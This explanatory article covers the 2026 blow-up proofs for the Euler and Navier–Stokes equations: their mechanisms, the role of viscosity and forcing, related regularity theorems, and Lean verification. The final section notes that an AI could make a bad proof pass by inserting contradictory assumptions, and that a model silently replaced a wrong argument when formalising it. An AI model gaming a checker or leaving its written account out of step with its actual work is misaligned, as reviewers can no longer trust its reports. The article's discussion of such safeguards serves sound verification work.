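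The shear gradually turns the wave, which eventually stops its growth. In the model of Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, a small number ε sets how slowly the wave turns, and the wave grows by at least a fixed multiple of exp(1/√ε). For ε = 0.01, that exponential is about 22,000. The turning is useful because the next wave needs both a strong shear and an older flow that pushes fluid across it in the right direction. Both proofs therefore have to show that each wave ends up strong and correctly oriented.

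All the waves must be present in the initial velocity, because no force can add them later. OpenAI treats each wave's early history as a boundary value problem. It prescribes how far the wave has displaced the fluid particles at time zero and when amplification begins, then solves for the motion in between. If each wave were instead started from a small initial value, tiny errors might excite unwanted growth before the wave is meant to amplify.

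This problem has a unique solution over a short enough time if the second derivatives of the pressure have a common upper bound. An ordinary sine wave would make that bound fail because it falls as steeply as it rises. OpenAI uses a wave that rises very steeply at the centre and falls gently everywhere else. The steep part supplies the shear and changes the pressure in the direction the bound allows.

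The initial velocities of the waves decrease so quickly that their sum is smooth. The solution starting from this sum cannot stay smooth past the time at which the stages accumulate. If it did, it would remain close to every finite stage, but the gradients of the finite stages grow without bound.

Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, points out that the argument gives only an upper bound on the blow-up time and does not locate the singularity. The argument also leaves open whether nearby initial velocities blow up. By contrast, in the November theorem of Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, for a periodic box, the speed stays bounded, the vorticity at the origin tends to infinity, and the velocity has a smooth limit everywhere else.

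### What the oscillations do in each proof

In the layered constructions, the amplified oscillations are the singularity, because the gradient of each layer drives the growth of the next. Removing the oscillations would leave a smooth base flow. In OpenAI's viscous proof, the pulses provide momentum transport for a collapsing vortex. The vortex would still blow up without them, but only under a force that becomes infinite.

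Layered constructions work because the fine layers hardly disturb the coarse ones, whereas OpenAI's proof uses fine pulses to change the momentum balance of the much larger vortex.

A layered singularity with bounded speed cannot occur in Navier–Stokes, because a viscous flow stays smooth as long as its speed is bounded. The layers would also have to survive friction long enough to drive the next ones. In Laín-Sanclemente's illustration, the frequency rises by a factor of about 10¹⁵ between the third layer and the fourth. OpenAI's pulses can stay much closer in scale to the flow that feeds them, because their wavelength shrinks only slightly faster than the annulus does, and new pulses replace those that friction destroys.

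Both constructions, however, use waves whose leading self-interaction cancels, and both improve the approximation towards the singularity until the force is smooth.

### Where the forced route came from

Alpöge and Buckmaster credit the strategy behind their own work to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Others also credit the two for OpenAI's strategy. Europa Press' *Claves del programa matemático español en la respuesta de la IA* (2026) presents the layer cascade as the basis of the AI solution. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) writes that the machine assembled its strategy "from a human program". In this view, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that one could attack the blow-up problem by allowing a force and then making it smoother.

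OpenAI says that its proofs "differ significantly" from those of Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that even the Euler theorems are different because only one has a force. Its Euler manuscript cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and notes that they also use one layer to amplify a finer one. The historical section of its Navier–Stokes manuscript does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the Euler proof used totally different means from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, while the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The manuscripts suggest almost the reverse about the mechanisms. The Euler proof amplifies successively finer waves, as the layered constructions do, although it needs a new way of choosing the initial velocity. The Navier–Stokes proof follows Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in seeking a singularity under an increasingly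 regular force, but their layers contain nothing like its collapsing vortex. OpenAI can therefore be right that its Navier–Stokes proof works differently, even if the forced approach was Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's idea.

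## What viscosity does in this flow, and what physicists expected

Friction would destroy the fine layers that drive the Euler singularities, and many researchers long expected it to prevent every singularity in a viscous fluid. It smooths a feature of width ℓ at a rate of about ν/ℓ², where ν is the kinematic viscosity, about 10⁻⁶ m²/s for water. In still water, a velocity difference across 1 centimetre lasts about 100 seconds, across 1 millimetre about 1 second, and across 1 micrometre about a millionth of a second. A collapsing flow has to pass through ever smaller widths, so by this reasoning friction should eventually stop it.

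### What the intuition leaves out

The flow's own motion also acts faster at small widths. Fluid moving at speed U crosses a width ℓ at a rate of U/ℓ, and dividing this by the viscous rate ν/ℓ² gives the Reynolds number, Uℓ/ν. If the speed stays bounded, the Reynolds number tends to zero as ℓ shrinks, and viscosity starts to dominate at a width of about ν/U. A collapse can continue only if the speed grows at least as fast as 1/ℓ.

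The speed cannot do this in some equations, such as Burgers' equation, ∂ₜu + u∂ₓu = ν∂ₓ²u, which describes a one-dimensional flow without pressure. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, and without viscosity the velocity develops a jump in finite time. Viscosity smooths the jump into a layer about ν/U wide. Nothing in the equation can accelerate the fastest parcel, so U never exceeds its initial maximum and the intuition is correct. In three dimensions, pressure can accelerate the fastest parcel, and nobody has found a comparable limit on the speed.

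Ordinary turbulence also seems to support the intuition. Andrei Kolmogorov estimated in 1941 that the typical velocity difference across a distance ℓ in a turbulent flow is proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so the Reynolds number falls like ℓ^(4/3) as ℓ shrinks. If we stir water into eddies 10 centimetres wide that move at 1 metre per second, the Reynolds number starts at 100,000 and reaches 1 at a width of about 0.02 millimetres, where friction smooths the motion. But this estimate describes typical fluctuations, so it does not exclude a special flow whose speed rises like 1/ℓ.

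### Who expected a singularity

Córdoba told Quanta Magazine, "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", although many people already expected one for Euler. The magazine dates the change in opinion to Hou and Luo's 2013 work on the cylinder and to several results over the following years, including a 2019 paper.

Leray suspected in 1934 that some viscous motions become irregular, and Tao proposed a way to build a singularity in 2014. By January 2026, many mathematicians suspected that the equations could break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026).

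One argument for expecting blow-up is an analogy with gases. Valentin Khrulkov and Vladimir Fanaskov (2026), in *Какие ваши доказательства*, point out that smooth flow in a compressible gas without viscosity produces shock waves by itself, which became a pressing practical problem with jet aircraft and nuclear tests. They consider it natural to suspect something similar in a viscous fluid. The analogy is weak because a shock forms by compression, which an incompressible fluid does not allow, and because friction can turn a shock into a smooth layer, as Burgers' equation shows.

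Many physicists and engineers may have had no firm expectation. Nikolai Zolotykh, who directs an AI research centre at Lobachevsky University, says in RIA Novosti's *Ученый объяснил, повлияет ли решение ИИ "задачи тысячелетия" на науку* (2026) that they used the equations successfully and paid almost no attention to the open question.

### How the core collapses against friction

OpenAI explains in its announcement that a singularity would have to form "despite the presence of viscosity", but the constructed flow also depends on viscosity.

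In the core, radial inflow, axial outflow and friction across the radius all act at rates of about 1/τ. Friction speeds up, as expected, but so does the flow, so friction neither becomes negligible nor stops the collapse.

The vortex also collapses slowly enough for friction to act. Integrating the rate 1/τ between τ = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶ gives ln(10⁶), or about 14, so friction has time to act across the core about 14 times. It can do so infinitely many times before the singularity. In Tao's singularity for an altered equation, friction acts at a rate of about τ^(−4/5), which integrates to only 0.3 between τ = 10⁻⁶ and the singularity.

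A simpler vortex, based on one that Johannes Burgers described in 1948, shows how this is possible. Near the axis of OpenAI's core, the fluid moves at roughly u_r = −2r/τ and u_z = 4z/τ. Suppose it moved like this everywhere, and add a spinning column whose vorticity falls off with radius like e^(−r²/δ²). The column keeps this shape, and its width δ satisfies

d(δ²)/dt = 4ν − 4δ²/τ.

The first term is the spreading due to friction, and the second is the squeeze due to the inflow. Without friction, δ would shrink like τ². With friction, one solution is δ² = 4ντ/3, and columns with other starting widths approach it. Between τ = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶, a column following this solution becomes 1,000 times thinner, compared with a trillion times thinner without friction. Its total circulation stays constant, so its top speed rises by the same factor as its width falls. Friction slows the collapse, but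 the squeeze keeps getting stronger, so the column's width still goes to zero.

This model prescribes an inflow with infinite energy, so it does not solve the prize problem. OpenAI's flow has to produce the inflow with finite energy, and the waves have to make the rotation grow slightly faster than in the model.

### Two Reynolds numbers

The core has different Reynolds numbers for motion towards the axis and motion around it. With ℓ_r for the core's radius, they are, in OpenAI's manuscript,

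Re_r = |u_r| ℓ_r/ν, which stays bounded,

Re_θ = |u_θ| ℓ_r/ν ≈ τ^(−h), which tends to infinity.

Friction stays important in this flow even though the Reynolds number tends to infinity, which usually suggests the opposite. The flow is axisymmetric, so rotation only carries fluid around circles on which the velocity components are the same everywhere. However fast the rotation is, it brings no angular momentum towards the axis. Only the radial and axial motion can replace the angular momentum that friction carries away, and that motion never becomes faster than friction by more than a constant factor.

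The shear amplifies the waves at about the rate of rotation. If Re_θ stayed constant instead of growing, the waves could not become ever finer relative to the annulus, and the short-wave approximations would not become more accurate as the flow approached the singularity.

Changing the fluid changes neither number, because lengths and speeds in the rescaled flow are both proportional to √ν, so the factors of ν in Uℓ/ν cancel.

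### Where the proof needs friction

In the annulus, friction ends each pulse after the shear has amplified it. In the core, friction pulls fluid on the axis away from the middle plane, against the pressure.

Friction also determines the flow in the exterior, where the fluid only circles the axis and the velocity does not depend on height. The azimuthal equation there is

∂ₜu_θ = ν(∂ᵣ²u_θ + ∂ᵣu_θ/r − u_θ/r²).

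This is a form of the heat equation, and OpenAI calls the region the "heat exterior". Far from the axis the rotation profile is proportional to X^(−1/2−h). Putting this into the formula for u_θ gives

u_θ ≈ q^(−1/2−h) · C (r²/q)^(−1/2−h) = C r^(−1−2h),

for some constant C. The powers of q cancel, so the speed at a fixed radius has a finite limit at t = 1 even though the speed of the core becomes infinite.

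Friction makes this outer fluid rotate slightly faster. Each ring of fluid gains angular momentum from the faster ring inside it and passes some on to the slower ring outside. If the speed were exactly proportional to 1/r, the gain and loss would be equal. Because it falls slightly more steeply, the gain is larger, and substituting the power law into the equation gives

∂ₜu_θ ≈ 4h(1 + h)ν u_θ/r².

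Friction reduces the total kinetic energy, but even in this simple part of the flow it can speed up some of the fluid by slowing down the rest.

The same velocity would not give a smooth forced singularity for the Euler equations. Without the viscous term, the momentum equation would require the force f + νΔu instead of f. In the core, νΔu grows like τ^(−3/2−h), so this new force would become infinite. A smooth forced Euler singularity needs a different flow, such as those in the layered constructions.

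### What would happen in water

The equations stop applying to a real fluid long before its speed becomes infinite. If we set the constant factors and the Reynolds number to 1 and ignore the small exponent h, we can estimate the core's radius as √(ντ) and its speed as √(ν/τ). Their product is always ν. For water, these formulas give the following values.

| Time remaining | Radius | Speed | What goes wrong |
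|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 mm | 1 mm/s | Nothing important |
| 10⁻⁸ s | 0.1 μm | 10 m/s | The pressure drops by about one atmosphere, so vapour bubbles may form |
| 4 × 10⁻¹¹ s | 7 nm | 150 m/s | The density changes by about 1% |
| 4 × 10⁻¹³ s | 0.7 nm | 1,500 m/s | The flow reaches the speed of sound |

In the last row, the radius is ν/U = 10⁻⁶/1,500 metres, or about 0.7 nanometres. A cube of that width contains only about ten water molecules, so a smooth velocity defined at every point no longer makes sense. The equations also assume that the fluid is incompressible, which becomes a poor approximation at about the same point because the speed is near that of sound.

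Gas molecules carry momentum between neighbouring layers, so the viscosity ν is roughly their speed times the distance they travel between collisions. Their speed is close to the speed of sound, so dividing ν by the speed of sound gives roughly that distance, which explains the coincidence for gases. In air, the division gives about 44 nanometres, and a molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions.

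Friction would also heat the fluid, converting roughly U² of energy per unit mass in the time remaining. At 1,500 metres per second, that is over 2 million joules per kilogram, enough to warm water by about 500 °C if it stayed liquid. This heating would change the density and viscosity, which the equations assume are constant.

At a higher Reynolds number, the assumption that the fluid is incompressible fails well before the assumption that it is continuous. In Duraiswami's example, water circles at 1 metre per second at a radius of 1 centimetre, which gives a Reynolds number of 10,000. If the water kept its angular momentum as it moved inward, it would reach the speed of sound at a radius of about 7 micrometres, which is still more than 20,000 times the spacing between molecules. According to OpenAI's announcement, one would have to track every particle individually to continue past a breakdown.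 In this example, though, one could first switch to equations that allow for vapour, heat and changes in density.

### Reactions from engineering

Engineers do not expect the theorem to affect their work soon. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, described its effect as "not much" in Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* (2026). In Freiberger's *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026), Hannah Fry, a mathematician who wrote her PhD on the equations, said she was "taking a moment to mourn the equations". Freiberger adds that the theorem does not affect practical uses of the equations, such as aircraft design and weather forecasting. OpenAI's vortex needs a precisely constructed force, an approach that many experts find unnatural, according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026).

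Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations have a "regime of validity", and that the singularity might help researchers understand where the equations are incomplete. The estimate for water suggests that this help will be limited, because it gives the approximate limits of the equations without using the theorem, and a flow can cross those limits without blowing up. For example, if the equations predict a speed of 10,000 metres per second in water, they no longer describe water accurately, even if the solution stays smooth forever.

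Beroz's complaint is about smooth flows. He says that about half the time and cost of developing an aircraft goes into physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because simulation software is inadequate. Even in the stirred water described earlier, the largest eddies are about 5,600 times as wide as the smallest. A computer would need roughly 180 billion grid points to resolve them all in a cube of water only 10 centimetres wide.

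## Whether the same flow could form without the force

Most mathematicians who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had in mind a fluid with no external force. Martínez-Zoroa, who helped develop the forced approach, says most other groups were studying that case. After OpenAI's announcement, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved", and Howlett calls the forced version a loophole in the wording of the prize problem.

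Statements (C) and (D), however, allow any smooth force that decays suitably, and Silvestre himself regards the prize problem as settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problem "has apparently been settled" and does not mention the force. Córdoba also defends the forced version on physical grounds, telling Howlett, "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force." That argument supports forces in general better than it supports this one, because OpenAI computed this force from the flow it was meant to produce. A more relevant defence is that OpenAI's force is flat at the singular point, so it does not directly push the fluid to infinite speed.

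However, even an extremely weak force can be indispensable. OpenAI's force starts each pulse at a tiny strength, and the shear then amplifies it. Without a force, every new generation of pulses would have to grow from disturbances already in the fluid. These could not simply be included in the initial velocity, as the waves are in the unforced Euler proof, because with viscosity one, friction reduces a wave of length 10⁻³ by a factor of about e^(40,000,000) in one unit of time. The flow would have to produce its fine waves from longer ones, at the right moment and in the right places.

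Constantin and colleagues point to a parallel in a shell model, which is closely related to the dyadic models. Palasek constructed a blow-up in that model under a smooth force that tends to zero at the singular time. He notes that the force cannot be dropped for the parameters that correspond to three dimensions, but the proof has not yet appeared.

In September 2026, Constantin and colleagues made progress on whether OpenAI's vortex needs its force. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used a different flow to study the separate question of whether any fluid can blow up without a force.

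### A theorem about analytic forces

On 17 September, nine days after the announcement, Constantin and colleagues posted a theorem about flows that resemble OpenAI's near the singular point. It makes four assumptions about a ball around the origin:

1. The force and its first two derivatives in space stay bounded up to the singular time.
2. At each earlier time the force is real-analytic in space, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point.
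3. The average of the velocity around the axis grows no faster than in OpenAI's flow. Its radial component is at most a constant times τ^(−1/2), and the other two are at most a constant times τ^(−1/2−h). Each radial derivative may add a factor of τ^(−1/2) and each axial derivative a factor of τ^(−1/2+h), up to second derivatives.
4. At each time the flow is exactly axisymmetric in some smaller ball around the origin, however small.

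Under these assumptions the velocity stays bounded near the origin, so no singularity forms there. The exponent h can be any number between 0 and 1/2. Outside the small symmetric ball, the theorem requires almost nothing of the waves beyond finite energy and dissipation.

OpenAI's flow satisfies every assumption except analyticity and becomes singular, so its force cannot be analytic. The zero function is analytic, so the force also cannot be zero throughout any neighbourhood of the origin during any final time interval before t = 1.

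### How analyticity spreads the symmetry

If an analytic function is zero in a small ball, its Taylor series there is zero, so the function is zero throughout any connected region that contains the ball and on which it is analytic. A smooth function that is not analytic can be zero on a whole region and nonzero just outside it. An example is the function equal to e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and to zero for x ≤ 0.

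Kahane proved that if the force is analytic in space, so is the velocity at every time before the singularity. The difference between the flow and a copy of it rotated about the axis would then also be analytic. Because the core is axisymmetric, this difference is zero there, and so it must be zero in the whole ball. This holds for every angle of rotation, so the flow would be axisymmetric everywhere and have no pulses. In OpenAI's construction, the pulses fill the annulus but vanish exactly in the core, which is possible only with a non-analytic force.

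Constantin and colleagues found a further obstruction in the exterior. The axial velocity is exactly zero there, but the upward drift makes it j₀τ^(−1/2−h) at the origin. If the force were analytic, the axial velocity would be too, and an analytic function that is zero throughout the exterior must also be zero at the origin. This argument doesn't use the growth bounds or the symmetry of the core.

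### Why the symmetric flow stays smooth

It remains to show that an axisymmetric flow with these growth bounds has no singularity. The angular momentum r u_θ stays bounded near the origin because the force can raise it only by a finite amount.

Suppose that, at a sequence of times approaching the singularity, the rates ∂ᵣu_r, u_r/r and ∂_z u_z do not all become small compared with 1/τ. Constantin and colleagues magnify the flow around points where one of these rates is still large. They stretch the radius by τ^(−1/2), the height by τ^(−1/2+h) and time by 1/τ, which keeps the magnified velocities bounded. Friction across the axis keeps its full strength. Friction along the axis is multiplied by τ^(2h) and the angular momentum by τ^h, so both disappear in the limit.

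In OpenAI's actual flow, the angular momentum survives. The waves make it grow like τ^(−h), which exactly offsets the factor τ^h.

Once the rotation is gone, nothing in the limit generates azimuthal vorticity, the spin of the fluid in planes that contain the axis. If the magnified points stay near the axis, the relevant quantity is ω_θ/r. The flow carries it around and radial friction spreads it out, and its largest magnitude cannot increase. Constantin and colleagues prove this as a comparison principle that holds even though friction acts in only some directions. The limiting flow has existed for all past time, and by the growth bounds ω_θ/r tends to zero in the distant past. Since its largest magnitude cannot increase from there, ω_θ/r is zero at all times.

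A short calculation completes the contradiction. Let V and W be the radial and axial velocities of the limiting flow, in magnified coordinates R and Z. Because the radial scale is much smaller than the axial one, zero azimuthal vorticity reduces to ∂W/∂R = 0, so W depends only on height and time. Incompressibility then gives

V = −½ R ∂W/∂Z.

This grows without bound as R increases unless ∂W/∂Z = 0. Since V is bounded, ∂W/∂Z and V are both zero. So none of the three rates can be large at the chosen points. A similar argument applies to points that move away from the axis under the magnification.

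The three rates are therefore small compared with 1/τ. Constantin and colleagues deduce from this that u_θ grows more slowly than any negative power of τ. They then deduce that the total squared vorticity stays bounded near the origin, which rules out a singularity.

### How an unforced singularity could escape

The theorem does not determine whether the fluid would still blow up if OpenAI's force were switched off shortly before t = 1. The velocity would then be analytic in space at every later time, so the waves could no longer stop exactly at the edge of the core, and some trace of them would reach the axis at once. This would violate the theorem's fourth assumption. Howlett therefore overstates the result in reporting that the theorem shows "unequivocally" that the blow-up disappears if the force is removed.

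Constantin and colleagues write that they do not know how to relax exact symmetry to allow an error that shrinks like a power of τ. They therefore do not rule out a vortex like OpenAI's in which faint tails of the pulses extend into the core. But the waves could not be faint everywhere, because the singularity is impossible, even under a non-analytic force, if the angle-dependent part of the velocity and its first three derivatives stay bounded in the whole ball.

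A singularity could also violate the growth bounds without its speed growing faster than in OpenAI's solution. If a flow changes as quickly along the axis as across it, the axial derivative of the radial velocity can grow like τ^(−1), while the theorem allows only τ^(−1+h), even if the speed grows no faster than τ^(−1/2). The older Type I results rule out singularities with this bound on speed in exactly axisymmetric flows, so the flow would have to depend on the angle.

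### Zhang's excluded profiles

In a preprint from April 2026, Qi Zhang limits only the speed at which fluid approaches the axis:

u_r ≥ −C τ^(−1/2).

Zhang proves that an unforced axisymmetric flow with finite energy and bounded initial angular momentum stays smooth if it satisfies this bound, which does not limit the speed of outward motion. He adds that essentially the same proof works with a smooth force of compact support. He still describes the general question for axisymmetric flows with rotation as open.

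Zhang (2026), in *On a Potential Type II Singular Model of the Navier Stokes Equations*, extends this to flows that depend on the angle. He considers velocities of the form

u_r = q^(−1/2) R,  u_θ = q^(−1/2−h) (E + E₂),  u_z = q^(−1/2−h) U,

in OpenAI's similarity coordinates. E is axisymmetric, and E₂ may depend on the angle but must shrink at least like some positive power of q. The other main conditions are that the profiles settle towards limits as τ → 0 and that the angular momentum grows at the rate τ^(−h). Zhang's theorem states that no such singularity exists, with or without a smooth force of compact support. A companion theorem allows u_r to grow faster than q^(−1/2) under some extra conditions.

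The proof magnifies τ^h r u_θ near the axis. In the limit, this quantity depends only on radius and time, and a maximum principle implies that it is zero, which contradicts the assumed growth.

These profiles closely resemble OpenAI's. Zhang thinks OpenAI's flow may satisfy the conditions of his companion theorem, which would contradict OpenAI's result, but he leaves some of the conditions unverified. He writes that he had not finished reading OpenAI's manuscript and does not claim a counterexample. Since a computer has checked OpenAI's proof, the flow must violate at least one condition if Zhang's theorems are also correct.

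The pulses are the likely reason. Their radial speed, about q^(−1/2−h/2), is too high for the first theorem. The companion theorem allows that speed but requires the rescaled radial velocity to converge uniformly to a pattern that is not zero everywhere. The pulses become ever finer relative to the annulus and average to zero over distances longer than their wavelength, so the only pattern they could converge to is zero. They do not converge uniformly to zero either, because their rescaled strength does not fade.

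Constantin and colleagues asked whether rotational symmetry of the curl of the force could replace analyticity in their theorem. Zhang cites another preprint that proves regularity under the same growth bounds with this symmetry assumption. Zero force satisfies both conditions, so both versions rule out blow-up in an unforced flow that meets the remaining assumptions.

### Local Reynolds numbers

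Other new criteria apply to any flow, whatever its shape. Bouzekri (2026), in *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations*, compares the speed with the vorticity at each point through the ratio

|u|²/(ν|ω|).

This is a Reynolds number that uses |u|/|ω|, roughly the distance over which the velocity varies, as its length scale. Bouzekri proves that a flow cannot blow up while this number stays below some constant smaller than 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77 wherever the vorticity is large. The threshold for "large" can grow, for example like τ^(−0.8).

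The proof tracks how ∫|∇u|² changes over time. Up to an arbitrarily small loss, advection contributes at most (3/(4ν))∫|ω|²|u|², while an exact identity gives a compensating term, −(1/√3)∫|ω|³. The negative term is larger if |u|² is less than (4/(3√3))ν|ω|, where the constant 4/(3√3) is 1/√3 divided by 3/4.

In OpenAI's core, |u|² grows like τ^(−1−2h) and |ω| like τ^(−1−h), so the ratio |u|²/|ω| grows like τ^(−h) and eventually exceeds any threshold. Another of Bouzekri's four criteria rules out blow-up if the time integral of (∫|ω|³ dx)^(2/3) is finite. For the core, the integrand is about τ^(−1−8h/3), so the integral is infinite.

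Bouzekri's theorems allow a force, so they cannot explain why OpenAI's flow requires one, but they can be used to test unforced candidates. If the speed grows only like τ^(−1/2) and the vorticity like τ^(−1), the local Reynolds number stays constant, and whether it reaches 0.77 depends on the numerical values in the profile.

### The unforced proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a smooth flow can blow up without any force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they numerically construct an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, then use rigorous perturbation theory to obtain an exact solution. He describes this as one of the routes people had expected to work.

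Written in terms of the time remaining, a discretely self-similar flow satisfies

u(x, τ) = λ u(λx, λ²τ)

for one fixed number λ > 1. The flow therefore keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. Leray's self-similar flows, which mathematicians have ruled out, do this for every λ and so never change shape, but a discretely self-similar flow can change shape between repetitions.

At the singular time the condition becomes u(x) = λu(λx), so the speed at a distance |x| from the singular point is about 1/|x|. The energy within a radius a is finite and proportional to a. The integral of |u|³ diverges logarithmically, as the theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák requires. If the pattern is bounded, the speed grows no faster than τ^(−1/2), and the Type I theorems imply that the flow cannot be axisymmetric. In OpenAI's flow, by contrast, the leading motion is axisymmetric, with smaller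 waves added to it.

The new singularity also differs from one that *The Positive Defect Problem* (Petrillo and Glimm, 2026) had proposed as a target for computer searches. Petrillo and Glimm looked for an unforced flow that loses more energy than friction removes, which would be enough to disprove (B). But such a loss cannot occur at a Type I singularity, because the energy near the singular point tends to zero. In their twelve simulations of turbulence, the transfer of energy to smaller scales did not continue past the scale at which friction takes over.

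Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorem covers both the whole of space and the periodic box, so it refutes (A) and (B) and gives a second proof of (C) and (D). Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the 79-page paper comes with about 600,000 lines of computer-checked Lean, which assume without proof that a certain numerical profile exists. As of 21 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had released only a cryptographic hash of the profile's data, a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. They had not yet published the data itself or the interval-arithmetic calculation that checks the profile.

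Lean checked that the profile implies a singularity, but the profile's existence rested on a calculation that nobody outside the team could yet repeat. Such an argument fails if the profile's error is too large. Tao considers the general strategy clear but says that the written proof still needs work. Preprints by Bouzekri and Zhang from the same month still describe the unforced problem as open.

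Even given the profile, the November proof would not settle whether a vortex like OpenAI's, whose pulses reach faintly into the core, could collapse without a force.

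## How the proof was checked

OpenAI published its proof as a manuscript for people to read and a Lean version for a computer to check. Its agents found the argument on 5 September 2026, and OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The computer check establishes that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement has the intended meaning, but it does not show that every step in the manuscript is right.

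### What the computer guarantees

A program called the kernel checks that each formal step in a Lean proof follows from what came before. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, stresses that the kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it with separate software.

Checking a proof also requires knowing what it assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets us pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets us treat equivalent objects as equal. A Lean file can also contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the prize problems, accepts a proof as a solution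 only if it contains no "sorry" and uses no axioms beyond these three. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen describe a similar standard in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They criticise how people interpret OpenAI's Lean code, but they accept that the code shows the theorem is correct.

An AI might still find a way to make a bad proof look valid. Rute (2025) gives the example of placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. The tool Comparator guards against such tricks. Someone writes a short challenge file containing the theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof, and Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem. Rute thought in December 2025 that the tool was at best in beta, but Lean's public leaderboard now uses it to verify submissions automatically.

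The code is in OpenAI's public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which includes instructions for running Comparator. Anyone can also repeat the ordinary check with two commands. One downloads Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the other compiles the proof.

### The statement a person has to read

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what Fefferman meant. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls this the "specification gap". People have to check the match themselves by reading the final theorems and the definitions they use, but they don't need to read the proof.

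The repository states two theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations. The first corresponds to (C) and the second to (D), and both have the same form:

for every ν > 0 there are an admissible u₀ and an admissible f for which no acceptable (u, p) exists.

Each theorem is a claim that no solution exists, so it would be too easy to prove if solutions were defined too narrowly or forces too broadly.

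Google DeepMind hosts a separate Lean version of Fefferman's four statements, which writes "smooth" as ↑⊤. In current versions of Mathlib, the same symbol without the arrow means "analytic", and requiring the solution to be analytic would make (C) trivial. For example, a smooth force that is zero until t = ½ and nonzero for a while afterwards is not analytic. An analytic velocity and pressure can only satisfy the equations with an analytic force, so no analytic solution exists for this one. The altered statement would therefore be true even if every flow stayed smooth forever.

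Lean also gives values to expressions that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. Its standard integral is zero for a function that is not integrable, so a flow with infinite energy could appear to have zero energy. Google DeepMind's version avoids this by separately requiring the squared speed to have a finite integral at each time. A velocity that is not differentiable gets a divergence of zero and would count as incompressible, but the smoothness condition excludes it. Mistakes of this kind would admit too many solutions, which would make (C) harder to prove.

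For the periodic box, Google DeepMind follows the erratum and requires the pressure to be periodic, so that (D) does not also refute (B).

Formal statements are sometimes faulty. In January 2026, users of the Lean forum Lean Zulip (2026) discussed a claimed Navier–Stokes solution. Tomas Skrivan recalled that the Lean statement of the problem used for the claim was mostly AI-generated and had "lots of issues". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warns that its own statements of the Hodge and Yang–Mills problems are incomplete.

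The first of OpenAI's two theorems, together with the standard theory of short-time solutions, implies that some smooth flow reaches unbounded speed. Neither theorem mentions a vortex, a growth rate or a fluid at rest. To learn where the speed becomes unbounded and how fast it grows, readers have to rely on the manuscript or examine the intermediate results in the Lean code.

### Where the manuscript and the Lean proof differ

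A model can turn a wrong argument into a correct Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an argument based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

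An AI that translates a long proof into Lean typically revises its code until Lean accepts it, but Lean does not check whether the code still follows the manuscript's reasoning. If the manuscript has a gap, the AI may supply the missing argument in the code and leave the manuscript unchanged.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's manuscript and Lean proof differ. One is in the correction cycle, where OpenAI divides each wave on the auxiliary torus by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. To control m derivatives of the result, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, and the Lean proof uses m + 5.

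The manuscript's count is correct. Let |k| be the size of the pair (k₁, k₂). If a function has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the amplitude of each wave is at most a constant times |k|^(−m−4). Taking m derivatives costs a factor of |k|^m, and the small divisor costs at most another factor of |k|, which leaves |k|⁻³. Roughly n pairs have size near n, so the sum over all waves behaves like

∑ n · n⁻³ = ∑ 1/n²,

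which converges. With the extra derivative, Lean's sum behaves like ∑ 1/n³ and also converges. The functions in the proof have derivatives of every order, so the proof can afford the extra one.

The other difference is in the uniqueness argument, which compares the constructed flow with a supposed smooth solution inside a ball of radius R. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. Let A be the square root of ∫|∇w|² over the ball and B the sixth root of ∫|w|⁶, both with a smooth cutoff at the edge. The two versions bound the effect of pressure at the edge by

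manuscript: (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)],

Lean: C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

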